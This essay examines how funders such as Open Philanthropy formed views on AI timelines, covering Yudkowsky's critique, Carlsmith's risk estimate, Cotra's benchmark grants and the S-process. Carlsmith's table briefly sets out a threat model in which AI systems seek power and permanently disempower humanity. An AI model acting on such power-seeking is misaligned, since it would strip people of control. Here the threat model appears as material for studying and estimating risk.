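Assigned dissent still seems better than none. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations on a business case than groups that sought consensus. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again, so a team that assigns a devil's advocate at every meeting may lose goodwill.

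Assigned critics may also choose an easy target. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, written for a training organisation's challenge, did not test the forecasts he relied on. Someone who believed in 2022 that transformative AI would arrive by 2030 would have challenged those forecasts first.

Sincere disagreement is hard to produce on request, but the written first estimates show who already disagrees. If nobody does, the team can invite an outsider, ideally one who has used different evidence, and use a devil's advocate only as a last resort.

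### One decision from start to finish

Suppose five people at a funder are deciding whether to fund a $4 million doctoral programme whose first researchers will finish in 2032. They have agreed in advance that the programme is the best use of the money if there's at least a 45% chance that transformative AI will arrive after 2032. A meeting that combines the practices above might go like this.

Two days before the discussion, the investigator circulates the facts about the programme and a one-sentence definition of transformative AI, but leaves out her own recommendation and probability. Everyone, including the approver, spends twenty minutes alone writing down a probability, the reasons for it, and one relevant fact the others may not know. They send these to a colleague acting as facilitator.

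**At the start.** The facilitator shows the first estimates and the reasons without names.

| Participant | First estimate | What it rests on | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | 30% | METR's time horizons | 40% |
| Investigator | 40% | METR's time horizons | 45% |
| First colleague | 35% | Deference to Greenblatt | 40% |
| Second colleague | 60% | How slowly companies adopt software | 60% |
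| Third colleague | 75% | An engineer whose AI agents keep failing | 65% |

In the discussion, the group starts with facts that only one person knew, so they discuss the engineer before METR's results, which everyone has read. The people with the highest and lowest estimates explain their reasoning, and the approver speaks last. The group discovers that the second colleague took "arrive" to mean that AI has already changed the economy, while the approver meant that someone has built it, so they agree on one meaning.

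**Second estimates.** Everyone privately writes down a new probability. The average has risen from 48% to 50%, so by the rule they agreed on, they should fund the programme. The facilitator points out that three of the five estimates rest on METR or on Greenblatt, whose view may also draw on METR's work. The facilitator then checks the average of the other two, which is higher and so wouldn't change the decision.

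The approver makes the decision and can overrule the average estimate if he explains why. The investigator records both rounds of estimates, the approver's reason for any override, any remaining disagreement, and an event that could happen in the next year and would change somebody's mind. The team can then score its forecasts later.

If the approver had opened the meeting with his 30% and the others had each moved 40% of the way towards him, the average would have been about 41% and they would have turned the programme down. That might have been the right decision, but they would have made it mostly because of who spoke first.

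The full process takes each person about an hour and a quarter, or a little over six hours in total. At an average of $10 million in grants per grantmaker each year, they could have made roughly $30,000 in grants in that time, less than 1% of this grant. The process isn't worth doing for a $20,000 travel grant. For an ordinary grant, the investigator and the approver can do a five-minute version. Each writes down a probability and its source before reading the other's, and they talk only if the difference would affect the decision.

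### Keeping the funder's opinion from grantees

A grantee has a stronger reason than a colleague to adopt a funder's views, because she may lose her income if she disagrees. The funder may then mistake her agreement for outside confirmation.

In the thread on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a researcher recalls working at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley academic group that Open Philanthropy funded. The researcher asked someone from Open Philanthropy for their view on a question, and the person declined to answer because they didn't want grantees to fit their views to the funder's. The researcher found this "quite frustrating" and argued that the Berkeley group was very opinionated and wouldn't adopt anyone's beliefs without questioning them.

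Both had a point. The staff member couldn't tell from one conversation which grantees would be swayed, and those who are swayed often don't know it. But the researcher lost a chance to hear and criticize an argument, and the funder lost that criticism. The researcher also thought people in the field deferred to Open Philanthropy mainly because of its reputation for good thinking, less because of its money. If so, staying silent with grantees wouldn't have helped much, since its reports were public. The staff member could have asked for the researcher's estimate first and then answered the question, as cb's manager did with her.

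In guidance it has published, Open Philanthropy asks programme officers to say when a thought is off the cuff and that they would defer to the grantee's judgement. When staff mentioned that an activity might be good, grantees had occasionally come back with a major proposal to do it, even though they had good reasons to think it was a bad idea. Investigators also need permission from grant decision-makers before they express "strong interest" in a project. When they can't reveal how interested they are, they should say so instead of being vague.

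Under the guidance, staff should still be open about a grantee's real chances and the criteria for a decision, because people waste months on proposals when they have to guess. A funder could therefore be frank about what it will pay for but wait to share its views on AI until it has heard the grantee's. This won't fully prevent anchoring, since a clever applicant can infer the funder's timeline from its list of funding priorities.

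Getting criticism is just as hard. Open Philanthropy's guidance suggests asking grantees what they'd say if they were complaining by the water cooler, or what other people might dislike about the funder's work. It also suggests that staff volunteer their own mistakes first, send out anonymous surveys, and seek out people who are habitually blunt or too powerful to care what a funder thinks. It recommends trying to change something tangible in response, even when staff disagree with the criticism. One reader proposed paying a bonus to the grantees who had most changed the funder's mind. Open Philanthropy replied that such rewards could take a fair amount of work to get right, and that it was often looking for smaller feedback on its processes. It offered no data on whether any of these practices had worked, and described its approach as far from fully developed.

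A commenter in the thread about Open Philanthropy's past beliefs suggested a way to keep an opinion private and still be accountable for it. The funder could write down its forecast and publish a *hash*, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the text and that nobody can turn back into the text. Years later the funder could release the forecast, and anyone could recalculate the hash to confirm that the text hadn't changed. The funder would need to add some random characters to the text before hashing it, because otherwise someone could hash guesses such as "our median is 2030" and "our median is 2031" until one matched.

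## Did a shared view on timelines steer Open Philanthropy's grants?

Without a dated record like that, people who disagree about what Open Philanthropy believed before ChatGPT have to argue from its reports, its blog posts and their own memories. Eliezer Yudkowsky started such an argument in December 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He had been telling people privately that the funder had got AI badly wrong, and he felt guilty that nobody had had a chance to refute him, so he asked insiders to try.

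### The charge

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for over twenty years and has received grants from Open Philanthropy. He claims that until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, two beliefs controlled the funder's spending on AI: that the median date for AGI was 30 or more years away, and that the chance of "utter ruin" from AI was 10% or lower. He thinks Open Philanthropy reached both beliefs through bad reasoning and promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

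His two main examples are Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, with its median of 2050, and a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith that put the risk at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalls staff telling him in person that these reports represented Open Philanthropy's view and that this sort of worldview would control MIRI's chances of getting a grant, so MIRI should expect to argue from those premises if it wanted money.

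He also said he would change his mind if somebody showed that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had decided where substantial sums went, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. It wouldn't be enough that staff could disagree in conversation, invite dissenters to give talks or write forum posts, or that public statements gave AGI a 10% chance by 2036. He compares those statements to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship, who interrupts the call to the lifeboats to announce a 10% chance that the ship will sink within a week. He set the cutoff at ChatGPT because he thinks it changed which opinions about AI make people lose respect for those who hold them.

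The rule about conversation is sensible, since a funder can let its staff say whatever they like and still make every grant on one set of assumptions. His treatment of the 10% is harder to defend, because a 10% chance of AGI within twenty years could justify spending a great deal of money. Whether the figure was a token concession depends on how the funder acted on it.

Yudkowsky made the same charge against effective altruists in Oxford, but replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* badly weakened that part of his case. Toby Ord cited his blind exercise of 2017, which had a median of 2034. The philosopher William MacAskill admitted that his own timelines had been wrong but said he didn't represent everyone there.

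### What had staff written about timelines?

The earliest detailed estimate is from 2016, when Muehlhauser reviewed what was known about when AI might do 95% of human occupations at least as well as a typical worker. He concluded that people knew very little. His 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years, and he called even that unstable. The same year, Karnofsky published a background post arguing for a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, according to Open Philanthropy's later list of its staff's writings on AI. The table adds estimates from the next six years. Their definitions of the milestone differ somewhat, so small differences between the estimates mean little.

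| Year | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Muehlhauser | 70% interval of 10 to 120 years |
| 2016 | Karnofsky | Over 10% by 2036 |
| 2020 | Cotra | Median of 2050 |
| 2021 | Tom Davidson ("semi-informative priors") | About 8% by 2036 |
| 2021 | Karnofsky | At least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100 |
| 2022 | Cotra | Median of 2040 |

The documents largely support Yudkowsky on this point. In 2020 and 2021, the best-known central estimates from staff were for dates at least 30 years away. Yudkowsky also recalls that leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected AI later than she did, and Karnofsky's estimate of 2060 was ten years later than hers.

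One of the most detailed replies also agrees with him. It appears to be by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, since the writer mentions having worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and having given an interview that matches AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). Shah says that if he had to ascribe beliefs to Open Philanthropy around 2020, he would pick a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin, though this would leave out a lot of detail. He had some knowledge of the organisation beyond what it published.

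Other people remember shorter timelines. MacAskill's impression is that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did, and that in 2017 some close advisers to its staff had timelines of 10 to 20 years. Another reply, probably by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research (Shah's comment mentions a similar argument by "Buck"), says that many staff had medians of less than 30 years. Neither reply cites a document, and both were written from memory years after the events.

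Confidentiality may explain why the shorter estimates left little trace. One commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* describes a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with the funder or whom it treated as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality because they worried that others would hear that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If such secrecy was common, a new grantmaker who relied on the public reports would have come away with longer timelines than some of her employer's advisers had.

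Davidson's 2023 report on how quickly AI might take off is the clearest sign that staff were working on shorter timelines before ChatGPT. It estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. It also includes the effect of AI speeding up AI research during that period, which Cotra's model had left out. Shah recalls that the report implied significantly shorter timelines than Cotra's model.

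There is good evidence that managers didn't hold the report back until short timelines were respectable, even though Open Philanthropy published it about two months after ChatGPT came out. The engineer who dates the model to December 2021 also says the report was basically final well before ChatGPT's release. Shah adds that a dysfunctional bureaucracy could hardly have noticed the change in mood, revised its strategy and polished a suppressed report in two months. This evidence doesn't meet Yudkowsky's test, though, because nobody has shown that the unpublished model affected a grant.

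### Was there a house view?

A member of Open Philanthropy's cause prioritisation team wrote in 2023 that it had no *house view* (a position held as an organisation) on AI timelines or the probability of doom. Open Philanthropy also said in October 2024 that it had no institutional view on AI and that its programme staff often disagreed. Shlegeris similarly thinks it makes little sense to ask what such a large organisation believed.

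Both official statements were made after ChatGPT came out, so they are weak evidence about 2020. Yudkowsky had already heard the objection and wasn't impressed by it. Even if an organisation had no official date, its approvers could all expect AI around 2050, and an applicant would notice little difference.

The 2023 statement says that the team's rough cost-effectiveness estimates depend heavily on the worldview assumptions someone plugs in, and that the team was considering regular surveys of senior staff to learn how their views were distributed. So somebody had to choose a date or a probability for each calculation, and as late as 2023 the organisation apparently didn't have regular data on what its senior staff would have chosen.

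When Cotra shared a draft of her report in 2020, she wrote that it didn't represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and asked people not to spread it widely in a "low bandwidth way". According to one commenter, she also noted that advisers she respected had shorter timelines. Her caveats are hard to reconcile with the claim that Open Philanthropy was promoting a 2050 timeline, at least at first. But if Yudkowsky remembers correctly, despite her caveats, staff later told an applicant that her report was representative.

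### The estimates of risk

Carlsmith reached his 5% by splitting an AI catastrophe into six steps, estimating the probability of each one given the steps before it, and multiplying. Yudkowsky calls this a "Multiple Stage Fallacy". He argues that people rarely give any single step a probability close to 100%, so almost anything looks unlikely when divided into enough steps. The last column of the table shows how much this could matter, by moving each of Carlsmith's estimates halfway to 100%.

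| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | Halfway to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically | 65% | 82.5% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build a safe version than one that merely looks attractive | 40% | 70% |
| Some systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 82.5% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 70% |
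| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 97.5% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **29%** |

A reader who thinks each estimate is somewhat too low would end up with nearly six times the risk. But multiplying is a valid way to combine the steps, and a critic who thinks 5% is far too low should be able to say which of the six numbers is wrong.

The 5% estimate was probably never typical of the people making grants. Shlegeris thought at the time that Carlsmith's paper was silly, and believes most people working on AI risk grants had higher estimates. Carlsmith added a note in May 2022 that his estimate had risen above 10%. That July, Cotra argued that AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced ahead using the most straightforward methods. In August, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover "under 10% or over 90%".

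All three statements came before ChatGPT, so "ruin under 10%" poorly describes what leading staff were saying by the summer of 2022. It fits 2020 and 2021 better. Yudkowsky doesn't find Karnofsky's range helpful, partly because a takeover could be defined to include good outcomes. Another commenter, though, had the impression that Karnofsky meant something catastrophic. Karnofsky says the top of a similar range today might be around 50%, so he has moved further from Yudkowsky on risk but closer to him on timelines.

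### Were the timelines wrong?

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can say for certain whether the estimates were right. A commenter called titotal raised this as an objection to the whole exercise. But some of the forecasters have since abandoned their estimates. Karnofsky, whose median is now about 2031, accepts that his earlier view may count as "bad AI timelines", depending on how foreseeable the change was.

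Not everyone agrees that 2050 was too late. Matthew Barnett, who studies AI's effects on the economy, points out that Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, or 20% to 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. His median date for this is around 2045. Someone who expects AI to outperform researchers in 2030 could still expect such growth to come much later.

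One commenter compared Cotra's record with Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky never published a median, but in 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 2030. Shortly after ChatGPT came out, he tweeted that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of their child living to see kindergarten. From these, the commenter inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI that could kill everyone and run the economy by itself, and guessed that Cotra's would have been about 2056. On these estimates, Yudkowsky did better if such AI arrives before 2037, which the commenter thought 55% likely, and Cotra did better otherwise.

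Yudkowsky rejected the comparison because he had told Cotra that neither of them knew the date. The commenter admitted that the bet and the tweet were partly jokes. They are weak evidence for a median estimate, but someone who keeps calling 2050 foolish is implying that AI will come much sooner.

On whether Open Philanthropy could have known better at the time, Karnofsky says he knows of very few people who made equally specific predictions that now look more accurate, and he credits Daniel Kokotajlo as one of them. Ord's exercise weakens this defence a little because most of Ord's colleagues already expected AGI by 2035, though they hadn't published their forecasts.

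### Did staff get their dates from each other?

If many staff did expect AI around 2050, they may have deferred to Cotra or reached the same date on their own. The written record contains more about whom the leadership listened to than about how junior staff formed their views.

Karnofsky himself has deferred a lot to others. He first encountered the idea of AI risk in 2007. For some years he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's arguments, and treated its lack of endorsements from people with relevant expertise as the most important evidence about them. He later wrote on Open Philanthropy's website that his views on AI risk and some other subjects had changed fairly dramatically, and that this had contributed to a significant shift in how the organisation approached them.

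His 2016 background post named Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as the technical advisers he had talked to most. He said they were close friends and relatively junior researchers, that they weren't a representative sample, and that relying too heavily on their thinking was risky. This is a good example of being open about deference. It also suggests that deference made Open Philanthropy take AI more seriously in 2016, since most people then assumed AGI was a long way off.

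The reports don't look like the products of a cascade. Cotra and Davidson used different methods and got very different answers. Cotra also relied on comparing computers with the human brain, an approach to which her colleague Muehlhauser had given very little weight four years earlier in a report on the funder's website. He did so partly because he saw no clear way to project improvements in algorithms, which Cotra tried to do.

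Yudkowsky grants that the staff were very earnest, but thinks they failed to stop "what plays well with our funders and friends" from influencing their beliefs about timelines, a subtler process than copying. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who knew several of them, replied that he had seen the reports as honest attempts to make reasoning public so that others could engage with it. He allowed that it was somewhat confusing that their authors worked at a big funder.

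Yudkowsky's explanation could be right even if staff were honest, because people often don't notice what has influenced them. But his theory is hard to test. If staff had wanted approval from the wider world, they would have said AGI was a century away. Yudkowsky can answer that they were balancing the opinions of several groups, but then almost any date between the public's and his own would fit his theory.

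Somebody could reach the ascribed level of risk without much deference, as Shah's own estimate shows. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that, before considering other researchers' opinions, he saw a very roughly 90% chance that AI wouldn't wipe out humanity even without extra effort from people like him. He was working at a group that Open Philanthropy funded, though, so he wasn't entirely outside its influence. He agrees that some communities deferred to the funder a lot, but thinks that the rationalist community around LessWrong defers just as much to Yudkowsky, and that both groups underestimate how much they defer.

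### Did the beliefs move money?

At least one belief about timelines steered Open Philanthropy's grants, but in the opposite direction to the charge. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that a better than 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was "important to my stance" on AI risk. Without that belief, he said, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but he wouldn't have planned to give it such high priority. Shlegeris cites this passage as evidence that the possibility of early AI shaped the funder's strategy long before ChatGPT.

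Shlegeris goes further and says he believes most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than in the beliefs Yudkowsky describes. If staff had done whatever was best assuming that AI was over 30 years away and the risk below 10%, he thinks their grants would have been massively different. Shah likewise doubts that those beliefs made much difference to grants for technical research. Both reason that a funder can do more good if AI arrives soon and is dangerous, so it makes sense to plan for that scenario even if it's unlikely.

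A funder might have to choose between a project that helps only if AI arrives by 2036 and an equally expensive one that helps only if AI arrives later. If the funder puts the chance of arrival by 2036 at 18%, the figure in Cotra's 2020 report, the first project is better when it would do at least 4.6 times as much good in its scenario as the second would in its own (82 ÷ 18). At 10%, it would have to do nine times as much good, and at 50%, an equal amount.

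So if the early project would do ten times as much good, all three probabilities lead to the same grant, and Shah is right that the beliefs hardly matter. If it would do only three times as much, the funder who gives 50% chooses the early project, while the other two choose the later one. Neither Shah nor Shlegeris gives a figure for this ratio. Shlegeris also calls his claim about where most of the money went "my sense", and says he isn't sure how to make it precise.

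Karnofsky argues in his defence that making good decisions is different from making good predictions. He compares himself to a trader, who works much harder on whether to buy a stock and which risks to hedge than on the full range of prices it might reach. He felt that a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty of reason to act urgently. He also points to his planning for timelines of ten, five and three years.

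He adds that some people with short timelines wanted him to maximise the amount of money going out. He wouldn't want more of that attitude now, even if AGI were a year away. His account may well be right, but he is recalling decisions he was responsible for, and he doesn't name a grant that came out of the planning for three or five years.

More recent evidence strongly suggests that timelines have had some influence on grants. Since staff came to expect AI sooner, they have closed a call for proposals to spend more time recruiting founders, and commitments for AI safety have grown several times over. Shorter timelines aren't the only cause, since the field also has more donors and more good projects than it did in 2020. But if expecting AI in 2030 affects how the funder works, its earlier expectation of AI in 2050 presumably did too.

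The effect was probably larger for public communication than for technical research. An experiment on a current AI model can be worth funding whether the risk is 5% or 50%, but a campaign to warn the public that AI will probably kill everyone is much harder to justify at 5%. Shah doesn't know whether Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund such work, but doesn't recall many projects in 2020 that were ready to be funded.

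This didn't satisfy Yudkowsky, who replied that when a funder thinks disaster is unlikely but pays for papers just in case, the papers tend to do more harm than good. He also thinks that nothing broke the logjam until ChatGPT, and that Open Philanthropy's influence was strongly negative afterwards. Shlegeris asked whether this meant his own claims wouldn't change Yudkowsky's mind even if they were true. The question was fair, because Yudkowsky had originally asked whether people who took early and dangerous AI seriously had any power over the money, and he was now arguing that the money had done harm.

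Shah and Shlegeris aren't neutral either, since Open Philanthropy has funded groups where both of them worked.

### MIRI's grants

Yudkowsky's most specific evidence is what staff told him about MIRI's chances. Nobody in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* confirmed or denied the conversation, so it rests on his memory. He doesn't say which proposal it concerned or whether MIRI lost any money because of it.

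According to one commenter, Open Philanthropy wrote that it could have given MIRI any amount between $0.5 million and $1.5 million for one grant, and that it chose the lowest because of the signal a larger grant would send. The commenter had also heard a rumour that academics had dismissed MIRI as cranks, and that staff feared for their own credibility if they associated with it. If so, the size of the grant depended on MIRI's reputation, and a funder with a median timeline of 2030 might have made the same choice.

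MIRI's funding then grew, and in 2020 it announced its largest grant up to then, $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy and another donor. The grant shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to give MIRI millions of dollars when its own best-known timelines were long. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because it came before both Cotra's draft and Carlsmith's report, and the conversation he remembers must have happened later.

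### Records that could settle it

Coefficient Giving probably still has documents that would be better evidence than anyone's memory. It could start by asking people who don't know about the dispute to read the write-ups of grants and rejections from 2016 to November 2022 and judge which timelines each one relied on. That would test Shlegeris's claim about where most of the money went. The rejections matter more, because if the charge is true, the damage would mostly have been to projects that never got funded.

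The old cost-effectiveness estimates would be especially useful. Someone could find the date or probability that staff used in each, replace a median of 2050 with one of 2034, and see which grant decisions would have changed. If very few would have changed, Shah is right about the technical grants.

One possible test is whether Karnofsky followed his plans for three, five and ten years. Another is how Cotra's colleagues responded in 2022, when she shortened her median timeline by ten years while still working there, shortly before ChatGPT's release. If their own estimates moved by a similar amount within a few weeks, and their notes cite her and no new evidence, they were probably deferring to her. To check this, Coefficient Giving would need dated forecasts from individual staff, and the 2023 statement suggests that it hadn't been collecting them.

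## Is forming a view worth a grantmaker's time if the funder hedges anyway?

Cotra started making grants soon after she shortened her median timeline in 2022. She wanted to base them on views as carefully argued as her research, and Open Philanthropy's leaders had some doubts about this. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she gave the case against her approach. A grantmaker needs months of talking and writing to work out how interpretability, control or any other research area might prevent a disaster, and gives out little money in the meantime. At the end, the grantmaker will probably find reasonable views on both sides, and will then want to spread the money over several approaches and defer to several people. The grantmaker might as well do that from the start.

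Cotra is sympathetic to this hedging argument, and wouldn't want a funder to put all its money behind her inside view. But somebody still has to choose the approaches and decide how much each one gets. A funder that splits its money evenly between ten research areas is treating them as about equally good, and an eleventh as not worth funding. A grantmaker can take those judgements from advisers, but then she needs a view about which advisers to trust.

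### Cotra's attempt to do both

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy for more than six years before making her first grant. Until then she wrote reports, largely because her manager, Holden Karnofsky, wanted them. She thinks the organisation would probably have paid an outside institute to do that research under other leaders.

Then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its foundation had promised grants to hundreds of people, who now feared they would never get the money or would have to give it back. Open Philanthropy put out an emergency call for proposals, and Cotra made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks. She liked parts of the work, but she couldn't look into anything very deeply.

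By then nobody was leading the technical AI safety programme, because the three people who had run it had left in 2021. In a hiring post from October 2023, Cotra estimated that the programme had recommended about $25 million in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023. Both amounts were considerably larger than those of the years before, when the programme had more staff. This fits the hedging argument fairly well, since a funder evidently didn't need a large team or a detailed strategy to give out more money.

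Cotra took over the programme in late 2023. For renewals, and for applicants who already knew the funder, she used her predecessors' heuristics about people and tried to decide quickly. She put the rest of her effort into one programme that she wanted to be able to defend in detail.

Open Philanthropy funded *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. In its request for proposals, it complained that almost no benchmark tried to measure how far AI agents could get on the difficult, open-ended tasks in most human professions. According to Cotra, this was by far the narrowest and most deeply justified request on technical safety that the funder had made. It described the properties of a great benchmark, gave good and bad examples, and included an application form for the details she cared about. She most often advised applicants to make the tasks harder, even if they thought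 them hard enough already. A companion request, which *Open Phil releases RFPs on LLM benchmarks and forecasting* describes as broader and less detailed, covered other evidence about AI's effects, from surveys to randomised trials.

The benchmark request led to about $25 million in grants, and the companion request to another $2 million or $3 million. Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* records one of the larger grants, $1.7 million to test how well language models can evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific research. Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* lists $547,452 for tests of the online work that software engineers, managers and accountants do. Its pages on Princeton's *AI R&D Benchmark* and Stanford's *LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark* list $863,143 to test whether AI can do AI research and $880,000 to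 test whether it can come up with ideas for that research.

Around the time Cotra moved into grantmaking, Karnofsky stepped back from running the AI team, and he later left the organisation. He had spent a lot of time arguing with her about the substance of her work. The remaining leaders were stretched and knew less about AI. She wrote them a long memo on why the funder should develop inside views about technical research, hoping they would argue with it and reach a shared position on how much to bet on the idea. As she recalls, they told her they weren't sure this was the best approach, but she could do it if she wanted.

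She had permission, but nobody to argue with, and she felt lonely. She tried to build a team, but found it hard to delegate and to hire people for an approach she hadn't fully defined. Several colleagues worked part-time on the benchmark grants, and she thinks she might have got through them faster alone. In September 2024 she took four months off. She came back to advise the new head of the funder's work on global catastrophic risks, which she enjoyed much more, and then left for METR.

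### Were the benchmark grants worth the effort?

Cotra is "pretty happy" with how the grants turned out. She says the wider attempt to make grants from inside views wasn't a wild success when she tried it by herself, though she still thinks her arguments had a lot of merit. She concedes that a sceptic could say she might have given out twice as much money with far less effort by taking the easy opportunities in ten areas.

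To see how good her grants had to be to beat that alternative, suppose the same effort could have produced either $25 million of benchmark grants or $50 million of ordinary ones. If the second $25 million would otherwise never have been spent, each benchmark dollar had to do twice as much good as an ordinary dollar. But a funder can spend the money later. If a delayed dollar does a fraction *d* of the good it would have done at once, each benchmark dollar only had to do 2 − *d* times as much. That is 1.2 times if delayed money keeps 80% of its value, and 1.5 times if it keeps half. Someone who expects transformative AI very soon should probably use a low *d*, so the hedging argument is stronger for people with short timelines.

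Nobody seems to have published an assessment of whether the grants cleared even the lower bar. The best-documented effect is that AI's scores on the new tests shortened Cotra's timelines. Changing the mind of a funder's leading forecaster is a real result, and other people could see the same scores. But it doesn't show that $25 million was the right amount, or that she wouldn't have learned the same thing from a cheaper set of tests.

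The grants may also have done some harm, because developers can use a good benchmark to improve their systems. A critic on the EA Forum pointed out that at least two of the grants went to professors who were also developing AI agents. Cotra knew about this concern and wrote a post about whether the requests for proposals would accelerate AI capabilities.

Her case is weak evidence about inside views in general. Within about a year, she lost her manager, took on a programme without a leader and learned to manage people. Someone who did as much thinking but had a colleague to argue with might have had a much better time. She says she did gain the ability to work with researchers on the best version of an idea and pitch it to them, which she doesn't think she could have done by averaging her advisers' opinions. That ability matters more now that the funder's AI staff start more projects themselves.

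### Letting one person decide

A funder can also hedge by giving different people money to spend on their own judgement. Karnofsky made the case for this in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy on *hits-based giving*. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He suspected that the best philanthropy was mostly of the second kind, with a few enormous successes making up for many failures, and he was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

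Committees rarely approve such grants. Karnofsky argued that a compromise between many people with different perspectives will probably be defensible but not extraordinary, because the case for an extraordinary grant often depends on knowledge that is hard to convey to others. He wanted the person who knew most about a cause to set its priorities, even against the opinion of most experts, though he thought it would be a bad sign if no experts agreed. Coefficient Giving restated its openness to this kind of risk in November 2025.

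The 50/40/10 rule turned the idea into a quota. Toner explains in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that grants in the last 10% of an officer's portfolio went through a much shorter approval process, with basic checks for risks to the funder. An officer with $10 million a year could spend $1 million on grants that her bosses might never have found convincing.

But discretion also makes borrowed views harder to detect. Karnofsky admitted that he lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, that he valued their advice, and that a funder like his could end up in an echo chamber. An officer might spend her $1 million on an idea that everyone she knows already likes. Her bosses would see a bold, unusual grant and have no easy way to tell that she got the idea from her housemates. Karnofsky's safeguards included looking for the best counterarguments before each decision, and having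 key staff understand the most important issues themselves instead of relying on friends and advisers. The second is more or less what Cotra later tried to do.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors, has a more formal method. It has organised about $152 million in gifts and grants since 2019, according to a copy of its home page on Longterm Wiki. In its *S-process*, several recommenders each judge the applicants, discuss them with one another and revise their judgements. Each recommender states how much good the first dollar to an applicant would do and how quickly further dollars would become less useful. Tallinn enters similar figures for the recommenders, depending on how much he wants to defer to each. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to give a small amount to whichever applicant they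 value most at that point.

An example with two recommenders, who have $100,000 each, shows how this differs from averaging. Nadia expects transformative AI in 2028, and Tom expects it in 2036. They score what each applicant could do with a first and a second $100,000.

| Applicant | Nadia, first $100,000 | Nadia, second | Tom, first $100,000 | Tom, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control experiments | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
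| Doctoral programme | 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Short training course | 7 | 6.5 | 7 | 6.5 |

Nadia gives her money to the experiments and Tom gives his to the doctoral programme. If Tallinn had averaged their scores instead, the experiments would have got 6 and the doctoral programme 5.5. The training course, which neither of them would have chosen first, would have got 7 and then 6.5, and received all $200,000.

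By the average of their scores, though, the training course is the better buy, worth 13.5 compared with 11.5 for the other two together. The S-process does better only if an enthusiast tends to know something that the other person doesn't. Suppose that whenever Nadia and Tom disagree about an applicant, the one with the higher score is right with probability *q*. The two favourites are then worth 3 + 17*q* together, which is more than 13.5 if *q* is above about 62%. That may well be true if Tom gave the experiments a 2 because he hadn't looked at them closely. It's less likely if both of them have studied the applicant, since the higher score may be a mistake. Adding recommenders makes such mistakes more common, because each applicant has more chances to impress someone who is wrong about it.

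The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) says that the process generally favours what at least one recommender is excited to fund. Twelve recommenders took part, split between a main track and two smaller ones with themes of fairness and freedom. The process recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, all from the freedom track, even though two recommenders publicly disendorsed the grant. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, was recommended $71,000 from the main track and $352,000 from the freedom track. Such gaps can arise without disagreement, because a recommender may leave out a favourite that someone else has already funded. The fund hedged against its own method by adding a simulated recommender with the average of everyone's scores, which directed $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended.

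A recommender in an earlier $9.6 million round noticed another weakness. There was more money than good proposals, so applicants mostly had to persuade one person that funding them was better than doing nothing. Any recommender in charge of the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it, but together they spent almost all of it. This recommender also thought that most of the others reasoned in similar ways, and that reputations and relationships within effective altruism strongly influenced the results.

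That is a serious problem for any funder that wants to hedge across people. If Tom had copied Nadia's timeline and her reasons, his scores would have matched hers and the experiments would have received all $200,000. Tallinn would have got only one opinion from the two of them. Hedging this way works only if somebody has already done the thinking, so it doesn't make forming one's own view a waste of time.

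### Regranting

*Regranting* is simpler than the S-process. A donor gives several people their own budgets, and each makes grants without needing to convince the others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does something similar with its Speculation Grants, which individual grantors can make to applicants before a round ends. In the 2024 round these came to $4.84 million, about a quarter of the total.

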